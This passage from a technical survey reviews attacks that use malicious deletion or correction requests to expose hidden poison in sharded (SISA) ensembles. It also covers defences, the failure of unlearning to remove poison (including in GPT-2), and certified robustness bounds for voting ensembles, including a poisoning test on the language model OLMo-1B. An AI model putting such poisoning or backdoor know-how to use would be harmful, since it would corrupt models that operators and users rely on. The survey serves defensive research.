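In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested a defence that does not reject requests, using a SISA ensemble. In their main attack, the attacker asks the operator to correct training images instead of deleting them, and may claim, for example, that the originals contain noise. The corrected images contain small changes that make the retrained model misclassify a chosen target.

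These changes work much like the gradient matching in *Hidden Poison*, so the altered images may have gradients that are unusual for their class. The defence looks for such images after the operator processes the requests.

For each class, the operator selects a fixed number of representative samples, called medoids. The set of medoids Q should minimise the total distance from every sample to its nearest medoid, with distances measured between gradients:

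Σ_j min_{i ∈ Q} ‖∇ℓ(z_i) − ∇ℓ(z_j)‖

Here z_i is a medoid, z_j is any sample in the class, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters. The operator then unlearns the medoids that are isolated from the other samples. Finding the best set exactly would take too much computation, so Qian and colleagues use a faster randomised search.

The experiment used 40 per cent of CIFAR-10, divided into five shards. The attacker knew the models' parameters and attacked three of the shards, just enough for a majority, to try to make the ensemble classify pictures of birds as dogs.

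| Training images altered | Attack success without defence | With defence | Accuracy without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 52.5% | 0% | 62.89% | 74.17% |
| 6% | 75.0% | 5.0% | 62.37% | 73.20% |
| 8% | 87.5% | 5.0% | 62.37% | 73.19% |
| 10% | 97.5% | 2.5% | 61.19% | 71.09% |

The defence almost eliminated the attack, but the large rise in accuracy makes it hard to tell why. Retraining the attacked base models may have improved the ensemble regardless of which samples the operator removed. Qian and colleagues did not report a comparison with removing random samples and retraining in the same way.

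On single models trained on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 62.5–100 per cent to at most 2.5 per cent, but it did not consistently improve accuracy. When the attacker altered 4 per cent of the samples, the defence lowered accuracy by more than five percentage points with both of the approximate methods tested.

Qian and colleagues say that their attack also works with complete deletions, but the defence tests used altered samples. A complete deletion leaves the operator no altered sample to examine. To defend against BAU, the operator would have to find the original poison, which stays in the training data. The poison's gradients might also be unusual, but nobody has tested whether the defence can detect it.

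### Healing with spare data

Jasiorski and colleagues propose repairing the model after a harmful deletion, a process they call healing. The operator keeps some data in reserve and replaces each deleted sample with a similar one, called a twin. In one version, the operator chooses the closest sample from a general reserve and uses it only if it is similar enough. In the other, the operator finds twins for the training samples in advance.

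They reserved 30 per cent of the training data, deleted 25 images from a single model, then trained it further on the remaining data and the twins. A CIFAR-10 model's accuracy was 66.76 per cent after one approximate unlearning method. Three passes through the data raised it to 91.41 per cent, slightly above the 90.97 per cent of a model retrained from scratch.

Most of the improvement probably came from the extra training. In two of six comparisons with the longer training period, training on the remaining data alone gave the best result. When influence functions were used to delete the 25 MNIST images with the worst logits, twins gave higher accuracy than random replacements after one pass (74.73 per cent against 65.70 per cent) but lower accuracy after five (87.73 per cent against 92.65 per cent).

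Jasiorski and colleagues did not test healing on an ensemble. They tested SISA only to measure the damage from deletions, and all their healing experiments began with approximate unlearning on a single model. Their conclusion that healing is especially effective for exact unlearning therefore has little support. Retraining from scratch without 25 images lowered the MNIST model's accuracy by only 0.15 points, so there was hardly any damage to repair.

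In a sharded ensemble, the operator could add a twin from the reserve to the affected shard during retraining. But a 30 per cent reserve would reduce each of nine CIFAR-10 shards from about 5,560 images to 3,890, and smaller shards already lower accuracy. Adding a twin would also do little against a backdoor, because training on a normal image does not make the model ignore the trigger. If the attacker's samples had entered the reserve, the chosen twin might itself be a poison sample.

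### Removing poison that the operator has found

If the operator identifies all the poison, exact shard retraining removes its influence completely. How much retraining this takes depends on which shards contain poison. BAU's trigger attack puts poison in every shard, so the operator would have to retrain the whole ensemble. After the single-image attack on nine CIFAR-10 shards, retraining about six base models would typically be enough.

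Approximate methods use less computation but may leave the attack in place. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025, revised January 2026), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested eight such methods on single models. They gave each method the complete list of poison samples and up to 10 per cent of the computation used for the original training. The models were the image classifier ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, and the language model GPT-2, trained on film reviews.

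No method removed every kind of poison. In one test, 1,250 poisoned images lowered the image model's accuracy to 69.62 per cent. Continued training on clean data raised it to 86.69 per cent, close to the 89.24 per cent reached by retraining from scratch. But this method generally failed against targeted poison, which is aimed at particular images. Gradient ascent reduced the effect of targeted poison on the image model, but when used against poison meant to lower overall accuracy, it reduced the model's accuracy to chance level.

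Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. Poison moves the parameters further than the same amount of clean data does, so undoing its effect takes more steps. It also seems to move them in directions that clean samples barely affect, so further training on clean data does little to reverse the change.

An operator might not notice the failure, because most of the methods performed well on a standard membership inference test. But when Pawelczyk and colleagues added known random noise to some training images, they found that the model's gradients still matched that noise after unlearning, so traces of the supposedly deleted images remained. *MUBox* (2025) also found that the results of removing identified poison varied greatly with the type of attack. One method preserved accuracy when it unlearned 2,500 wrongly labelled CIFAR-10 images but not when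 it unlearned 5,000.

If the operator finds only some of the poison, a model retrained from scratch can relearn the trigger from the rest. This is why Schoepf had more success with an approximate method, which lowered accuracy by 1.41 per cent on average. The method builds on SSD, one of the eight methods that failed in Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different attacks, which may explain the different results, and neither tested an ensemble.

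*Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* describes a way to find poisoned training samples after someone notices a misclassified input. The operator alters that input, looks for training samples whose estimated influence on the prediction falls sharply, and retrains without them. In a sharded ensemble, the operator could search each base model that gave the wrong answer, and would have to retrain only the shards where the search found poison.

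An operator who suspects a deletion request is malicious could also honor it and stop using all other data from the same contributor. If the poison and the mitigation samples came from one account, this would remove both without refusing anyone's deletion. No study here tested this approach. An attacker could defeat it by planting the poison from a second account, and the operator would lose useful data with every false alarm.

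## How many deletions or poison samples a vote can withstand

An operator who cannot recognise malicious samples may still be able to prove that a small number of them could not have changed a prediction. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the version of this proof that fits SISA best. Its scheme, DPA, was designed as a defence against ordinary poisoning, and like SISA it trains one base model on each of S separate shards and takes a vote. For each input, DPA gives a certificate, which is a number of training samples that can be inserted or deleted without changing the ensemble's answer, whatever those samples are.

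The studies below calculated such certificates or tested ordinary poisoning. What they imply for malicious deletion requests is mostly an inference.

### From the vote gap to a certificate

Each sample belongs to one shard, so inserting or deleting it changes the training data of one base model. At worst, that base model switches its vote from the winning label to the runner-up. The winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains one, so the vote gap falls by two. After ρ changes it has fallen by at most 2ρ, and the winner is safe as long as

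ρ ≤ (v₁ − v₂ − t) / 2

Here v₁ is the number of votes for the winner, v₂ is the number for a rival label, and t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The certificate is the largest whole number that satisfies this for every rival.

Suppose 25 base models give 15 votes to one label, 8 to a second and 2 to a third. At worst, three changes make the result 12 to 11, so no three changes can alter the answer. Four changes could make it 11 to 12, although the proof does not show that any set of four samples would do this.

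DPA breaks ties in favour of whichever tied label comes first in a fixed list. The rule makes no difference in this example because the gap is odd. With votes of 14, 8 and 3, three changes could produce a tie at 11. The certificate is then three if the winner comes before the runner-up in the list and two otherwise.

Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may belong in a different shard.

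### Fixed shards and repeatable training

The certificate compares an ensemble trained with the changed samples to one trained without them, so it needs each base model to be identical whenever its shard is the same in both cases. To ensure this, Levine and Feizi assign images to shards by the sum of their pixel values, as discussed earlier, so an image's shard depends only on the image itself. They also sort the samples in each shard before training and set the random seed to the shard's number.

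SISA's random split lacks this property. Adding one poison sample could change the shuffle and, with it, every shard. An operator could instead assign samples to shards and slices by a fixed rule, and make training repeatable. This would also solve the problem with adaptive requests, because retraining from scratch would always reproduce the same ensemble. The certificate already allows for the worst possible placement, but an attacker who knew the rule could more easily aim deletions at every shard and force more retraining.

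### Applying the certificate to both stages of the attack

The certificate limits what deletion requests can do to the trained ensemble. It applies to ordinary SISA, even with a random split, because the operator leaves the base models for unaffected shards unchanged. The operator can also count affected shards instead of samples. If the vote gap for an input is seven, deletions confined to three shards cannot change the answer.

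The certificate can also limit the effect of the poison that remains after the deletions. Exact unlearning leaves an ordinary poisoned ensemble, so the mitigation samples no longer count. If the certificate for an input, calculated on the final ensemble, is at least as large as the number of poison samples, the ensemble gives the same answer for that input as one trained without the poison. This stage does need fixed shards and repeatable training.

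The operator does not know how much poison there is, so a large certificate does not show that an answer is correct. If an attacker has backdoored all nine base models, an image with the trigger may receive nine votes for the attacker's label, which would give the wrong answer a certificate of four.

### Why nine shards can certify at most four changes

With nine base models, the largest possible vote gap is nine. Four changes could reduce a unanimous vote to 5 to 4, and a fifth could reverse it. In general, a vote across S shards can be certified against at most S/2 changes.

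BAU's trigger attack used between 300 and 1,500 poison samples against nine shards, far more than any certificate for nine shards could cover. An operator would need at least 3,000 shards and a unanimous vote to certify a prediction against 1,500 changes. On CIFAR-10, each shard would then hold about 17 images.

An attack that exceeds the guaranteed limit may still fail, because the proof assumes that a single sample can switch a base model's vote. This assumption is far too pessimistic for the trigger attack on CIFAR-10, which used about 167 poison samples per base model. It is much more accurate for the single-image attack, where ten poison samples were enough to control a vote among nine base models. A certificate that covers every kind of attack therefore could not guarantee that an ensemble like that one would withstand many more than four changes.

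### Certified results for larger ensembles

Levine and Feizi used many more shards than the SISA experiments did. The last column of the table gives the largest number of inserted or deleted samples at which at least half of all test images were both correctly classified and certified.

| Data set | Shards | Ensemble accuracy | Average base model accuracy | Changes certified for half the images |
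|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 76.97% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 49.54% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 56.39% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 35.17% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | 23.20% | None |
| GTSRB | 50 | 89.20% | 73.94% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.90% | 35.64% | 4 |

More shards allow a larger vote gap, but each base model trains on less data, so the models are weaker and more likely to disagree. On MNIST, 3,000 base models trained on about 20 images each still produced a strong majority for most digits. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of shards from 50 to 250 lowered both accuracy and the median certificate. With 1,000 shards, the ensemble misclassified more than half the images, so there was no median certificate.

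These figures apply when the attacker can choose different samples for each test image. But an attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has to use one set of changes for all the images. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) calculates how many predictions a single set of changes can alter at once.

### Bagging certificates and deletions

*Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) proves a similar guarantee for bagging. Each base model trains on m samples drawn at random from the n training samples. Because m is much smaller than n, most base models are not trained on a given poison sample. The guarantee depends on g, the probability that a randomly trained base model votes for the winner minus the probability that it votes for the runner-up.

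If the attacker can only delete samples, the certificate is the largest whole number below

n · (1 − (1 − g)^(1/m))

For insertions, the limit is n · ((1 + g)^(1/m) − 1). With 50,000 training samples, 500 per base model and g = 0.4, these formulas certify 51 deletions and 33 insertions. The certified limit for modifications is 22. Jia and colleagues found the same ranking in their experiments. They explain that a deletion only shrinks the clean training set, while a modification removes a clean sample and adds a bad one.

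This suggests that bagging withstands deletions of clean data better than it withstands planted poison. However, the proof averages over random draws, so it does not cover an attacker who knows which samples are in each draw if the operator keeps those draws after a deletion.

On MNIST, with 1,000 base models trained on 100 samples each, the bagging ensemble correctly classified and certified 91.1 per cent of test images against 100 arbitrary changes. DPA, with 1,200 shards, reached 92.11 per cent against 100 insertions or deletions. The bagging certificates are statistical estimates, and Jia and colleagues set the chance of at least one wrong certificate in the whole test set at 0.1 per cent.

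Deleting a sample takes fairly little computation when each base model trains on a small draw. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 1,000 base models with 500 samples each, so a given image would be in the training sets of about ten models. Retraining those ten means processing about 5,000 samples, compared with 1,000 for DPA with 50 shards.

### Why overlapping data can improve a certificate

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) presents Finite Aggregation, a method that trains base models on overlapping training sets. It divides the data into S × d small parts and trains S × d base models, using a fixed rule rather than random draws to assign each part to d of them. Each base model still trains on about 1/S of the data, so its accuracy hardly changes.

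In Finite Aggregation, one sample can affect d votes, but there are d times as many votes as in DPA, so the share affected is the same. The certificate improves because those d base models may not all vote for the winner. A model that votes for the runner-up cannot reduce the gap, and one that votes for a third label can reduce it by only one. DPA's certificate is based on the worst case, in which every changed sample takes a vote from the winner, whereas Finite Aggregation's is based on the largest reduction in the gap that each part could cause.

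For part j, let w_j be the share of its d base models that vote for the winner, and r_j the share that vote for the rival. Changing a sample in that part can reduce the gap, as a share of all votes, by at most

(1 + w_j − r_j) / S

This value is never more than 2/S, the figure for DPA. To certify several changes, the operator adds up the largest of these values and checks that the total does not exceed the gap, with an allowance for ties.

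The same overlap makes deletion require more computation, because the operator has to retrain d base models for every deleted sample. With S = 50 and d = 32 on CIFAR-10, each deletion means retraining 32 base models on about 1,000 images each, a total equal to almost two thirds of the training set's size.

### A second round of voting

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) improves the certificate without training more models. The base models first vote as usual. All of them then vote again between the top two labels, each picking the one it scores higher. Base models that originally chose a third label now add to the gap.

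In the example with votes of 15, 8 and 2, suppose the two base models that voted for the third label both rank the winner above the runner-up. The second round ends 17 to 8, and an attacker needs five changes to reverse it. The attacker could also try to keep the winner out of the second round or get the third label into it, so the certificate depends on whichever attack needs the fewest changes. Here the certificate rises from three changes to four, provided that at least two of the eight models that voted for the runner-up rank the winner above the third label.

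Rezaei and colleagues also tested a version of DPA that trains several copies of each base model with different random seeds and averages their scores. The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 with S = 50. The certified columns give the share of test images that were both correctly classified and certified. The last column follows from each method's design.

| Method | Models trained | Certified at 10 changes | Certified at 20 changes | Models retrained per deletion |
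|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 46.44% | 19.36% | 1 |
| DPA with run-off | 50 | 49.09% | 21.30% | 1 |
| Finite Aggregation, d = 32 | 1,600 | 50.31% | 19.93% | 32 |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off, d = 32 | 1,600 | 52.55% | 21.97% | 32 |
| DPA with 32 copies and run-off | 1,600 | 61.51% | 47.61% | 32 |

The run-off seems the best choice for an operator who expects frequent deletions, since it adds no retraining. It can slightly lower accuracy when nobody attacks, because it also uses base models that are unreliable on the input.

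Most of the large gain in the last row came from the extra copies. At ten changes without a run-off, 32 copies reached 60.89 per cent, compared with 50.94 per cent for 16. It is unclear why doubling the copies helped so much, because the same increase made almost no difference on GTSRB.

### Certificates from 2024 to 2026

All these methods assume that one sample can switch a base model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many training labels an attacker would have to change to switch each base model's vote to each of the other labels. It then finds the combination of switches that changes the ensemble's answer with the fewest label changes.

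On CIFAR-10, with one type of base model, an ensemble with ten shards was certified to withstand a median of 219 label changes, compared with 173 for one with 1,000 shards. The older method could not certify more than five changes with ten shards. Mohgaonkar and colleagues conclude that very large ensembles are not always necessary. In several tests, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than an ensemble.

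Their result covers only changed labels and assumes that the images are trustworthy. BAU adds new images, so these certificates do not cover it. The result is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks. Deletion is also a problem because the base models share features learned from all the unlabelled images, so removing one image exactly would mean relearning those features and retraining every base model.

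A similar calculation for deletions could still help a small ensemble. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) describes a way to bound how far a model's parameters can move if the operator removes up to n training samples. It suggests using this bound to certify that a prediction would survive retraining. If all nine base models agreed and each had such a certificate, an attacker would need at least n + 1 deletions in each of five shards to change the vote, or 5(n + 1) in total. With n = 20, that would be 105 deletions instead of five.

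*Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) proposes a related use of certification while SISA is retraining. An attacker who sends enough requests at once can take every base model offline. If a base model's prediction is guaranteed not to change after up to k deletions, the operator can keep using it until retraining finishes. The attacker then needs many more requests to stop the service.

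Small training sets remain a problem. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies models that learn from networks of linked items. When an attacker can poison both labels and links, the data is usually too sparse to split into more than about ten shards. In this setting, the ensemble had hardly any useful certified accuracy against even one poisoned label or link.

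### Tests of ensembles under ordinary poisoning

Ensembles often resist more poison than they are certified to withstand. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports a test in which an attacker manipulated 10 per cent of the preference data used to train a small language model, OLMo-1B. An ensemble of 20 models voted on each token, or piece of text. For one target, the attack succeeded 35.7 per cent of the time against a single model and 1.49 per cent of the time against the ensemble. A vote among 20 models can certify resistance to at most ten changes, far fewer than the attacker made. Under exact unlearning, the result should also apply to poison that mitigation samples had hidden.

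Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, tested ensembles of up to 21 random forests on two-class tabular data. The attacker changed randomly chosen labels or feature values. Changing labels considerably damaged a single forest, but even the smallest ensemble gave protection. Changing feature values had almost no effect even on a single forest. Random changes are a weak attack, so these results are little evidence of how well an ensemble would withstand an attacker who chooses which samples to plant or delete.

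DPA's proof for insertions and deletions also does not cover their way of dividing the data. They group samples with a hash, then assign each group's samples to the forests in turn so that every forest receives an equal share. Inserting or deleting one sample can therefore move later samples to different forests. In a deletion attack, removing a sample from its forest and retraining that forest might not give the same ensemble as dividing the remaining data again.

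Carefully chosen label changes are harder to resist. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) describes an attacker who knows the training data and the algorithm. The attacker tries changing individual labels, keeps the change that lowers accuracy most, and repeats. Retraining a whole tree for every trial would take too long, so Timber retrains only the part that a change affects. The attack also works on random forests, and two defences reduced the damage but didn't stop it.

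An attacker could probably adapt Timber to search for harmful deletions, since removing a sample also tends to change only part of a tree. In a sharded ensemble, the attacker would have to repeat the search in enough shards to change the outcome of the vote.

*Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2025) questions whether an operator should spread poisoned samples evenly across base models. Its method scores each sample for signs of poisoning and uses the scores to assign samples to base models. It keeps suspicious samples because some would be harmless. In tests with changed labels, the method was more robust than existing ensembles, provided that the training set was already sufficiently robust.

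Assigning samples to shards unevenly could help against a deletion attack. If the operator confined all the poison to four of nine shards, the other five base models could still outvote those four after the mitigation samples were deleted. If the scores instead separated the poison from its mitigation samples, some base models would make the error before any deletion, and the operator might notice. But the scores depend on the rest of the training set, so deleting one sample could change which shards other samples belong in. The operator would then have to either keep an assignment that retraining from scratch might not reproduce, or move samples and retrain several base models.
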